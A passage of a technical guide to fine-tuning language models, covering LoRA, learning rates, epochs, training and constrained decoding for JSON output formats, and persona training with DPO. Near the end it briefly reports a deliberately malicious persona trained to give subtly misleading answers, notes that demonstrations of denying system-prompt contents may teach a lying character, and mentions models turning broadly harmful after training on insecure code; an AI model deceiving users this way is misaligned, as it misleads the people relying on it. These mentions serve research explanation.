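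For datasets of the usual size, LoRA performs almost as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared the two methods in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using nine Qwen and Llama models and four customer datasets from Baseten, where they work. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss on held-out examples in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Increasing the LoRA rank helped up to about 64. Thinking Machines also got worse results from adapting only the attention layers than from adapting only the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trained parameters.

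People often recommend LoRA because it is supposed to forget less, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the experiment with invented authors, LoRA lost 7.4 points on general benchmarks and full fine-tuning lost 9.6. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but it compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, not with full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model when both had learned about the same amount. LoRA forgot slightly less on a general-knowledge test (20.1% against 21.4%) but more on medical questions (50.4% against 46.5%). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces most of LoRA's forgetting to a few strong new directions that it adds to the weight matrices, and shows that shrinking these after training reverses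 much of the forgetting.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Many comparisons run each method only at the learning rate that is best for the new task. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate learns less but also forgets less, and in that paper's experiments some fully fine-tuned checkpoint always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. The loss in learning can be large, though. When Prashant and colleagues used a low rate on the invented authors, forgetting fell to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts dropped to 65.8%. Cost is a good reason to choose LoRA, but a developer who is worried about forgetting should measure it with either method.

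### Learning rate and batch size

Learning rates don't carry over between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio at about 33. The gap between these estimates is smaller than it looks, because O'Neill and colleagues tested rates spaced about a factor of three apart. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a common mistake is to switch the code to LoRA but keep the old rate. The model then barely changes, and the developer may wrongly blame LoRA or the data.

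O'Neill and colleagues found that a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-3}$ was close to the best for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, almost regardless of batch size. But *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics with LoRA, and its best rate rose more than fivefold as the batch size grew from 16 to 128 examples. At a batch size of 16, accuracy was 20.0% at the best rate, 11.7% at $1.1\times10^{-3}$ and 1.5% at $2\times10^{-3}$. The best accuracy was about 20% for all three batch sizes tested, so batch size mattered little once the learning rate was tuned for it.

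| Source | Method | Batch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, on OLMo 2 | Full | 256 prompts | $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Lambert, on Olmo 3 | Full | Packed sequences | $5$–$8\times10^{-5}$ |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Full | 16 or 64 | about $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| O'Neill and colleagues | LoRA, rank 64 | 8 to 64 | $1\times10^{-3}$ |
| *Learning Rate Matters* | LoRA, rank 128 | 16 | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
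| *Learning Rate Matters* | LoRA, rank 128 | 128 | $1.1\times10^{-3}$ |

Lambert attributes part of Olmo 3's higher learning rate to packing, which puts more useful tokens into each batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows larger steps, but it also means fewer steps per pass through the data. With 5,000 examples, one pass takes 625 updates at a batch size of 8 and 79 at 64. Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that both methods did best with small batches.

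Developers usually raise the learning rate over the first few updates and then lower it gradually. Lowering it matters most when the rate is high. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, O'Neill and colleagues found that a constant rate worked better than a falling one at $10^{-4}$ but worse at $10^{-3}$. At $3\times10^{-3}$, the constant-rate runs became unstable and ended with a loss far above the lowest they had reached.

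### How many epochs

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. O'Neill and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Loss on held-out examples reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose, while an LLM judge's scores on the task held steady or improved. General instruction-following got worse in about half the cases. On a customer-support dataset, one fully fine-tuned model scored 0.78 on a test of checkable instructions before training, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Using LoRA didn't prevent this decline. In all 12 comparisons, training on 10,000 new examples gave a lower held-out loss than the same amount of training on 5,000 repeated examples.

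Kopiczko and colleagues seem to contradict this. They held the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied how often they repeated each example. One epoch on 51,200 reasoning examples gave the Olmo model an average of 17% on three hard maths and science tests. Thirty-two epochs on 1,600 examples gave 39%, even though the team had chosen the learning rate to suit the single-epoch run. Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its responses, since an unfinished response has no answer to mark.

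The studies agree that a rising held-out loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse at its task. They differ on the side effects, and their set-ups may explain why. Kopiczko and colleagues started from base models, which had little instruction-following ability to lose. They measured forgetting with a multiple-choice knowledge test scored from the model's probabilities for each option, so it wouldn't show whether a model had stopped following instructions.

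For a format or persona built on an existing assistant, two epochs is a sensible starting point, and new examples help more than further passes. For long reasoning on a base model, many more epochs may help. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly all the training tokens correctly. The right number still varies, and too many epochs can hurt. Their 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 8 epochs and had lost more than half its accuracy by 128. Repetition also lowers entropy, which matters if RL comes next.

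### Before starting the run

1. Turn one processed example back into text and highlight the tokens that count towards the loss. The highlighting should begin with the first token of the response and include the end token.
2. Compare its prompt, token by token, with what the deployed software sends.
3. Count the examples over the length limit, by type.
4. Compute one example's loss by hand, then alone, in a pack and in a mixed batch.
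5. Train on 20 examples until the model reproduces them, endings included. If it can't, suspect the code or the learning rate before the data.
6. Try at least three learning rates on a small subset, chosen for the method in use.
7. Save the untrained model's scores on general tests and its answers to a fixed set of prompts. Lambert's example script prints such answers every 50 updates. A base model rambles and garbles its role markers at first, and within a few hundred updates it should give short answers that stop.

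## Training a model to keep to an output format

Keeping to an output format is the easiest behaviour to test, because a program can do most of the checking. Developers can also enforce a format without training, by blocking invalid tokens as the model writes. But the values within the format can still be wrong, so a good set of demonstrations concentrates on them.

Suppose an office-supplies firm wants to turn customers' emails into orders. Its ordering system accepts records that match the following schema, written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for what a JSON record may contain:

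```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "is_order":   {"type": "boolean"},
   "po_number":  {"type": ["string", "null"]},
   "items": {"type": "array", "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"product":  {"type": "string"},
                     "quantity": {"type": ["integer", "null"]}},
      "required": ["product", "quantity"],
      "additionalProperties": false}},
   "deliver_by": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"},
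   "unclear":    {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}},
 "required": ["is_order", "po_number", "items", "deliver_by", "unclear"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Every record must have all five fields and no others. The purchase-order number, the quantities and the date can be `null`, and `unclear` lists the fields that a person should check.

### Demonstrations for the ordinary case and the exceptions

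In the ordinary case, a customer asks for 12 boxes of A4 paper and 3 staplers by 14 May 2026 and gives the purchase-order number 20718. The response is the record, with nothing before or after it:

```
{"is_order": true, "po_number": "20718",
 "items": [{"product": "A4 paper, box", "quantity": 12},
           {"product": "stapler", "quantity": 3}],
 "deliver_by": "2026-05-14", "unclear": []}
```

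If the same email leaves out the purchase-order number, the demonstration has `"po_number": null` and is otherwise identical. The `unclear` list stays empty because there is nothing for a person to interpret.

An ambiguous value needs different treatment. Another customer wants 3 staplers by 05/06/2026, which could be 5 June or 6 May. The demonstration doesn't guess:

```
{"is_order": true, "po_number": null,
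 "items": [{"product": "stapler", "quantity": 3}],
 "deliver_by": null, "unclear": ["deliver_by"]}
```

Some emails contain no order at all, such as one asking whether the firm still sells fountain pens. The model still has to return a record, because the software expects one:

```
{"is_order": false, "po_number": null, "items": [],
 "deliver_by": null, "unclear": []}
```

Demonstrations can mark a missing value with `null` or an empty string, as long as they all use the same one. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), which fine-tunes small models to find merchants' details in bank transactions, uses an empty string. However, a program can wrongly treat an empty string as a real value.

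The prompt doesn't always need to include the schema. In the bank-transaction work, models trained on a prompt that only listed the ten keys still wrote well-formed JSON. *ProfVLM* (2025) trained a model to grade people's skill from video, using a prompt with no template. Before fine-tuning, the model didn't produce the required structure. After one epoch, the grade field was present and valid in 100% of responses and the comment field in 96.7%, and both later reached 100%. This schema was easy because it had only two fields, but the result suggests that a model can learn a single fixed layout with little training.

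Writing thousands of emails and matching records by hand would be slow. In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) generated training examples for a similar task, converting old manufacturing records into structured data. They had a language model generate completed records first, then turn each one into untidy prose with filler sentences, varied layouts and different table styles. The correct record is known in advance, so nobody has to label the text. For the order task, the developer could also choose how often a record contains a `null` or an ambiguous date. The test set should still consist of real emails, since generated ones may state every value more clearly than customers do.

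### Three measures of success

A response can parse as JSON, satisfy the schema, and have the correct values. Each measure is stricter than the one before. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 test emails:

| Measure | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response parses as JSON | 990 | 99% |
| Record also satisfies the schema | 970 | 97% |
| All values are also correct | 900 | 90% |

Of the 100 failures, 10 don't parse, perhaps because a friendly sentence comes before the record. Another 20 parse but break the schema, for instance by writing the quantity as the string `"12"`. The other 70 satisfy the schema but contain a wrong value, so no validator would catch them. A developer who reported only the 99% parse rate would miss 90 of the 100 failures.

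Emails without an order need a separate score, because if they make up 5% of the test set, a model that invents an order for each one could still score 95% overall. Small differences between two models' scores may be due to chance.

Parsing rules can completely change a test's result. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B to answer school maths questions in JSON. Only 0.2% of its responses parsed, and its accuracy was zero. When they enforced the format and restricted the answer to a number, accuracy was 86.7%. Parsing often failed in their experiments because models wrapped valid records in a Markdown code fence, the markup that displays text as code. Many programs remove the fence before parsing and would have accepted those records. Developers should settle the parsing rules before comparing methods, and should test with the same parser that the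 product uses.

### Tool calls and long tasks

In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool described in the prompt and a JSON record of arguments. The surrounding software then adds the tool's result to the conversation. For the office-supplies firm, a stock check might take a product and a quantity as arguments. The three measures apply to the arguments, but the developer also has to count calls to the wrong tool and unnecessary calls.

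Errors add up over a chain of dependent calls just as they do over the tokens of one response. If 99% of calls are valid and failures are independent, the chance that 20 calls in a row are all valid is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

To get through all 20 calls 99% of the time, the model would need a success rate of about 99.95% per call.

Retries help a lot with invalid calls, because the software can detect them. If the software returns an error message and the model's second attempt also has a 99% chance of being valid, the chance of getting through all 20 steps rises to 99.8%. The gain may be smaller, since a model that has misunderstood an argument can repeat its mistake. Retries don't help when a call is valid but contains the wrong quantity, because the software doesn't report an error.

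### How constrained decoding works

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe constrained decoding as a loop around the model's usual generation:

1. From the schema and the text so far, the software works out which next tokens are allowed.
2. The model computes its usual probabilities.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
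4. It samples a token and adds it to the text, then repeats the process until it samples the token that ends the response.

Suppose an email asks for "a dozen" staplers, and the model has just written `"quantity": `. The schema allows an integer or `null` here. With a made-up vocabulary of four tokens, the third step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
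|---|---|---|---|
| `12` | 0.45 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `"` (to begin `"a dozen"`) | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| `null` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `about` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.60, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.60. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls this total the feasible mass, $\alpha$, and shows that the KL divergence between the masked distribution and the model's own is $\log(1/\alpha)$, or about 0.74 bits here. If a model has already learned the format, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and masking changes very little.

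Sometimes the format allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field. Software can insert those tokens without running the model for each one, which saves time. In tests on function-call schemas by Geng and colleagues, the Guidance library took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for ordinary generation. Another library, Outlines, took 30.3 milliseconds per token and needed about 3.5 seconds to process each schema first.

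### Why masking can change which valid answer wins

Masking acts only on the next token, but the probability of a whole record depends on all its tokens. Suppose the schema also has a delivery field that accepts only "next day" or "standard post", and a customer writes that next week is fine. For the first word, the model gives "next" a probability of 0.6 and "standard" 0.4. After "next", it gives "week" 0.9 and "day" 0.1. After "standard", it gives "post" 0.9 and "delivery" 0.1.

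| Value | Model's own probability | Restricted to valid values | With token-by-token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| next day | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| next week | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| standard post | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| standard delivery | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives "standard post" six times the probability of "next day". But both first words are allowed, so the mask changes nothing at the first step and "next" keeps its probability of 0.6. At the second step, the only valid continuation is "day", so the firm sends the staplers by next-day delivery to someone who was happy to wait.

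For a valid output $y$, the two distributions are

$$p_{\text{restricted}}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{P(\text{valid})}, \qquad p_{\text{masked}}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}.$$

The first divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, here 0.42, so their relative odds don't change. The second divides by a number that depends on the path, 0.1 for "next day" and 0.9 for "standard post", so an output gets a bigger boost when its forced tokens are less likely.

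*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that sampling exactly from the restricted distribution is intractable in general, and that several methods approximate it. One simple method is to generate whole responses and discard the invalid ones. This gives the right distribution, but takes about 2.4 attempts on average in this example and far more when valid responses are rare. Changing the schema to fit what customers actually say is often easier, in this case by adding an option for a later date.

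### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees in principle that a completed response satisfies the schema, but in practice this depends on the software. Geng and colleagues tested six systems on schemas drawn from a collection of 9,558, mostly from real software projects, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. They distinguish the schemas a system accepts from those for which its output passes a validator. The commercial systems covered fewer schemas than the open ones, but were very reliable on those they accepted. A developer should therefore check that the chosen library enforces, for example, the date format in the order schema, and should still validate the finished records.

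A response can also reach the length limit before its closing brace. Reddy and colleagues found that 90.8% to 98.0% of constrained responses from four models followed the required structure on a set of competition maths problems.

The guarantee covers only the format, so a record with 120 boxes of paper instead of 12 still satisfies the schema. If `quantity` had to be an integer and the customer had written only "some staplers", masking would force the model to supply a number.

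Even field names can affect the values, because each name is in the model's context when it writes the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, replaced the field name `steps` with a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. On school maths, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's from 60.5% to 48.5%. It is therefore worth rerunning the tests after renaming a field.

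### Does a format make the model reason worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter format requirements did more harm. Critics replied that the constrained and unconstrained set-ups weren't comparable. Studies from 2026 have tried to separate two possible causes of the harm: asking for a format in the prompt and masking tokens during generation.

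Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the format request in the prompt. They tested ten models on maths, science and logic, with and without masking. All six open-weight models were less accurate on average than when they answered freely. The researchers estimate that the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points and masking by 1.6. Of the four closed models, the three more recent ones lost no accuracy on average from the request.

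Reddy and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to masking. On the competition maths problems, describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered the scores of six open models by between 0.2 and 5.2 points, and masking then lowered them by another 9 to 28. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 76.0% to 70.8% and then to 47.6%.

Much of this disagreement may come from the scoring. That comparison counted correct answers in any format. The same paper also reports stricter scores, which require a correct answer in a valid structure. By that measure, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% with prompting alone and 47.6% with masking, and masking lowered none of the six models' scores by more than 0.4 points. So on these problems, the correct answers lost through masking seem to have been ones that a person could have used but a program couldn't. On a set of symbolic maths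 problems, however, masking lowered the strict scores of four of the six models.

Nguyen and colleagues find no harm from masking and prove a result that helps explain why. Each $\alpha_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability of a valid output. In the delivery example, "standard post" rose from 0.36 to 0.40. Masking therefore can't reduce expected accuracy if the prompt stays the same, the schema allows the correct answer, and a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. But the proof doesn't show that masking makes the right answer the most likely one. In the same example, "next day" rose far more, from 0.06 to 0.60, mostly by taking probability from an answer that was invalid anyway.

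Their experiments on eleven open models mostly fit the proof. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Qwen3-8B already kept to the JSON format, so enforcing it left accuracy at 75.6%. Requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised accuracy to 79.6%. Reddy and colleagues found the opposite on school maths, where requiring an integer instead of accepting any string lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.4 points. They report a much larger drop for a 3-billion-parameter model, but that figure may be a mistake, because the starting score matches the one reported elsewhere in the paper for the 7-billion-parameter model.

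It is still unwise to have a model do all its reasoning inside a JSON record. With the output constrained in both cases, Llama 3 8B solved 2.0% of the last-letter problems when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer. But Geng and colleagues found gains of up to 4% from constrained decoding on their tasks, so whether there is any lost accuracy to recover depends on the set-up.

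In Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on 100 hard maths problems with or without a long JSON template, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the template. Haiku scored 80.7% when asked for the same content in prose, so the longer prompt explains only part of the fall. Much of the rest came from responses that ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues saw no loss when the same Haiku model answered maths problems in JSON, but Fan's template also required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values and a check on every step. A schema that makes the model write a lot can reduce accuracy even when a small one doesn't.

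In Fan's results, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems when it answered freely, 51% in the provider's plain JSON mode, 34% with the long template, and 10% when forced to reply with a function call. When forced to make a function call, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning first. An agent that has to reason before it acts needs to be able to write text before the call.

Letting the model reason first usually recovers much of the loss. Haiku recovered to 82.0% when it solved the problem in prose and then converted its solution to JSON. Reddy and colleagues generated a free draft and then constrained only the final record, which raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 47.6% to 58.6%. Its drafts were still much more accurate, at 76.0%, and in the four smaller models they checked, the second step turned between 16% and 27% of correct drafts into wrong answers. Some of the gain comes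 from generating more text. With the same total tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 28.6% to 32.2%.

Nearly all of these experiments use maths or logic puzzles, whereas extracting an order from an email is mostly copying. The harm is therefore likely to be small for most emails, but the model does have to do some reasoning when a customer asks for "the same as last month, but double the paper".

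### Combining SFT with reinforcement learning

RL is well suited to teaching formats because a validator can score a whole record, provided that the model already produces some valid records. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL on 20,000 pairs of text and records, then with SFT on 10,000 examples that each explained how its schema was filled in from the text. SFT more commonly comes before RL. The RL took about 20 hours on eight processors, and the SFT took 3 hours on one.

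One reward averages the share of fields with the correct value and the similarity in length between the model's record and the correct one. If the model gets one digit of the purchase-order number wrong and the other four fields right, the reward is $(0.8+1)/2=0.9$. If every value is wrong but the length is right, the reward is still 0.5. The other reward depends only on whether the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags. A firm that can't tolerate wrong quantities would want a reward that penalises wrong values more heavily.

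Agarwal and colleagues report robust schema adherence compared with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this comparison can't show how much RL added to SFT. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes work by Lu and colleagues (2025) on about 40,000 schemas, in which RL with a detailed validator did better than ordinary SFT.

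### How format training fails

A model trained on one schema may not follow another. If the firm adds a currency field next year, the model may leave it out, because the date came directly after the items in thousands of its training records. Constrained decoding would force the field in, but the model would not have been trained to fill it. If the schema is likely to change, the demonstrations should include it in the prompt and vary it by renaming, removing and reordering fields, so that the model can reliably determine the layout only from the prompt. The developer should then test the model on schemas absent from the training data.

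Invented values are more dangerous because the records look perfect. If every demonstration contains a purchase-order number, the model learns to always output one, and may produce a plausible number when the email has none. Training on emails with missing values reduces this, as does a schema that allows `null`. It also helps to train the model to quote the exact text that supports each label, as *PVminerLLM* (2026) does when extracting information from patients' messages. A program can then check that the quote appears in the message, although this doesn't prove that the label is correct.

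The model can also produce the format when nobody asked for it. A model fine-tuned only on emails and records may answer an ordinary question about returning a stapler with `{"is_order": false, ...}`. The most useful counterexamples to include in training are similar to the extraction prompts, such as the same emails with a request for a one-sentence summary or a polite reply. If the firm used LoRA, it can also load the adapter only for extraction and use the original model to answer questions.

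Format training doesn't always improve the content of a model's output. *ToxiREX* (2026), a paper on a dataset for analysing toxic online conversations, tried SFT on GPT-4o's annotations with the schema in the prompt, then enforced the schema during generation. None of the three models tested, which had between 270 million and 20 billion parameters, beat a simpler baseline. The experiments were preliminary, and the paper leaves open whether a similar approach could work.

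### Choosing a method

It makes sense to begin with a clear prompt, a schema and a few examples, since these cost almost nothing to change. The errors on the test emails then point to the next step:

| Result on the test emails | What to do |
|---|---|
| Enough records are valid and correct | Keep the prompt |
| Values are right, but records don't parse or break the schema | Add constrained decoding |
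| Records are valid, but the model ignores the firm's rules for missing or ambiguous values | Use SFT |
| Errors are concentrated in emails that need some working out | Let the model reason first, then constrain only the record |
| A small model must handle one schema in large volumes | Use SFT and constrained decoding together |
| The schema changes often | Prefer a prompt with constrained decoding, or use SFT on many schemas |

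SFT and constrained decoding work well together because they deal with different errors. SFT makes the allowed tokens likely, so the mask rarely has to force an unlikely one, and the mask prevents the few syntax errors that remain. The developer can check this by recording how often the mask blocks the model's first choice. Frequent blocks at the same field may mean the schema has no place for something that customers keep writing. If the model runs on a service that doesn't offer constrained decoding, a validator can catch the same syntax errors after the response is complete and trigger a retry.

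## Training a stable persona

Developers can't check a persona with a parser, so they have to judge it from many conversations. A stable persona passes three tests:

- It is the same across topics. An assistant that is frank about a café's rent should be just as frank about a weak essay.
- It lasts through a long conversation, including the turn where the café owner brings up the signed lease for the sixth time.
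- It survives pressure to drop it, such as an instruction to stop acting and answer normally.

A stable persona can still change its answers when the facts change.

Anthropic added a character-training stage to its Claude models in 2024 but published few details. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the practice as still largely unexplored in the public literature in mid-2026. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, gave the first open recipe.

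### From a constitution to a trained model

The recipe starts with a constitution, here a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for a humorous persona begins "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The café assistant's constitution might include "I keep an objection until someone gives me a reason to drop it". Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, and revised the wording after testing early models.

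The first training stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rather than SFT. To make each pair of responses, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a prompt with the constitution in its system prompt and an instruction to embody it. The student, the model under training, answers the same prompt with no such instruction. The teacher's answer is the preferred response $y^+$ and the student's is the rejected response $y^-$. The training data leave out the system prompt, as in context distillation. For the café prompt, $y^+$ would maintain the objection about the rent, while $y^-$ would probably describe merits in the plan.

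The DPO loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become. At the start both are zero, so the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of $y^+$ by 5 and lowers that of $y^-$ by 15. With $\beta=0.1$, the value the team used, the bracket contributes $0.1\times 20=2$ and the loss falls to 0.13. The gradient from this pair also shrinks to about a quarter of its starting size, so training concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't yet separated.

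This loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the log-probability of $y^+$ fell by 5 and that of $y^-$ fell by 25, the loss would also be 0.13, even though the wanted response had become less likely. Maiya and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss on $y^+$, multiplied by 0.1, which counteracts this. They also added a KL-divergence penalty to keep training stable.

The second stage is SFT on 12,000 transcripts that the model generates after DPO. The team sampled 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts that ask the model to reflect on its character, for instance in an encyclopaedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. The other 2,000 transcripts are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The copies may discuss anything in half of these conversations, and in the rest the system prompt invites them to reflect on themselves. The reflections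 often restate the constitution in new words, which ordinary answers to users seldom do. The conversations have more varied prose, which the team found improved the model's output after training. Both stages used LoRA at rank 64, and SFT made one pass through its data.

A developer who wants to use only SFT can replace the DPO stage with context distillation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) had gpt-oss-20b answer questions with a constitution in its instructions, then kept the helpful answers that broke none of the rules. A second judge removed answers whose written reasoning relied on the model's built-in policy instead of the constitution. This check matters because a reasoning model can reach an acceptable answer through reasoning that the developer wants to replace.

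### What each stage adds

To separate the effects of the two stages, Maiya and colleagues tested whether a model could return to its persona after an out-of-character reply. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the user then asked for more. A model trained on one of the personas wrote the next reply, and a classifier had to identify which of the 11 personas it belonged to. The classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, was much higher after both stages:

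| Model | After DPO | After DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The SFT stage also added about 8 million tokens of training, compared with about 6 million in the DPO data. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the self-written content rather than from longer training. Training length may well matter, since *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that the amount of training made more difference than most details of the constitution, although phrasing the constitution as declarative statements did help. In those experiments, too, Gemma models took on a character much more readily than Qwen models.

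### Which traits the model expresses

Maiya and colleagues measured a model's personality through its "revealed preferences", because a model's description of itself often doesn't match how people perceive it. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's prompt, and an LLM judge decided which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 responses, covering about 150 traits, the team calculated an Elo score for each trait. On the usual Elo scale, a trait rated 200 points above another wins about 76% of their pairings.

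Before training, the three models had different trait rankings. Qwen leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", while Gemma's highest-scoring trait under one version of the prompt was "anxious". The average rank correlation between models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also expressed opposing traits less often, even though the constitutions mostly describe wanted behaviour.

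This convergence is good evidence that the training changed more than a few phrases. But all three students learned from GLM 4.5 Air, so some of their similarity may come from its style. The same model also judged the responses, and could have favoured traits expressed in its own style.

### Prompts, steering and training under pressure

Writing the persona into the system prompt takes far fewer resources than training. A developer can also use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. The developer finds this vector by comparing activations from ordinary responses with activations from in-character ones.

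Maiya and colleagues tested all of these methods by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and the fully trained models kept their personas best on average. An LLM judge also compared the coherence of responses. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model:

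| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Steered models tended to exaggerate. Asked about vaccines, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic wrote in capitals and joined dozens of words with hyphens, while the trained one made an ordinary sarcastic remark. Gemma's result in the comparison with the system prompt has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is compatible with no difference. For a model that already adopts personas well, a prompt may be enough if nobody tries to make the model drop the persona.

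The pressure test treats every departure from the persona as a failure, but some of its instructions are reasonable, such as the one asking for a neutral, natural tone. A user who finds a poetic assistant tiring should be able to get plain answers, so a developer may not want the highest score. The café owner could reasonably turn off the assistant's jokes, but the assistant should still raise its objection about the rent. The café assistant's test set should therefore score tone and substance separately.

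Persona training left general abilities mostly intact. The team ran five standard benchmarks on three of the 11 personas and reported notable losses only for the malicious one, whose constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. With that persona, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. However, Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with both benign personas, while gaining more than 10 on another benchmark. Gains and losses like these can offset each other in an average, so it helps to check each score as well.

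The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, and the team recommends checking the results with human raters and other judges. The evidence is good for varied topics and brief pressure but limited for long conversations, because the test of returning to character had only two turns.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why a short constitution can change so much behaviour. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict what all kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, credit the general idea to earlier writers.

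On this view, each demonstration is evidence about the Assistant, and training makes the model more like the sort of character who would give that response. A strict version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. For characters $c$ and demonstrations $(x_i,y_i)$,

$$P(c\mid \text{data}) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c).$$

Suppose the café assistant could be a frank adviser or a stubborn contrarian, and both are equally likely at first. A demonstration in which the assistant keeps its objection under pressure doesn't help distinguish them, because both characters would do that. But if the adviser would withdraw the objection with probability 0.9 when the owner corrects the rent figure, and the contrarian with probability 0.1, a demonstration of that withdrawal makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the adviser. This is a further reason to include exceptions in the training set, though Marks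 and colleagues consider the strict version of this account too strong for the evidence.

Demonstrations can also imply traits that the developer didn't intend. For example, if an assistant must keep its system prompt confidential and the demonstrations show it denying that it knows what the prompt contains, the model may learn to simulate a character who lies. Demonstrations in which the assistant openly says it can't share the prompt are safer.

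#### Evidence for and against

Some of the evidence comes from unexpected effects of training. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. In other experiments, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in other situations.

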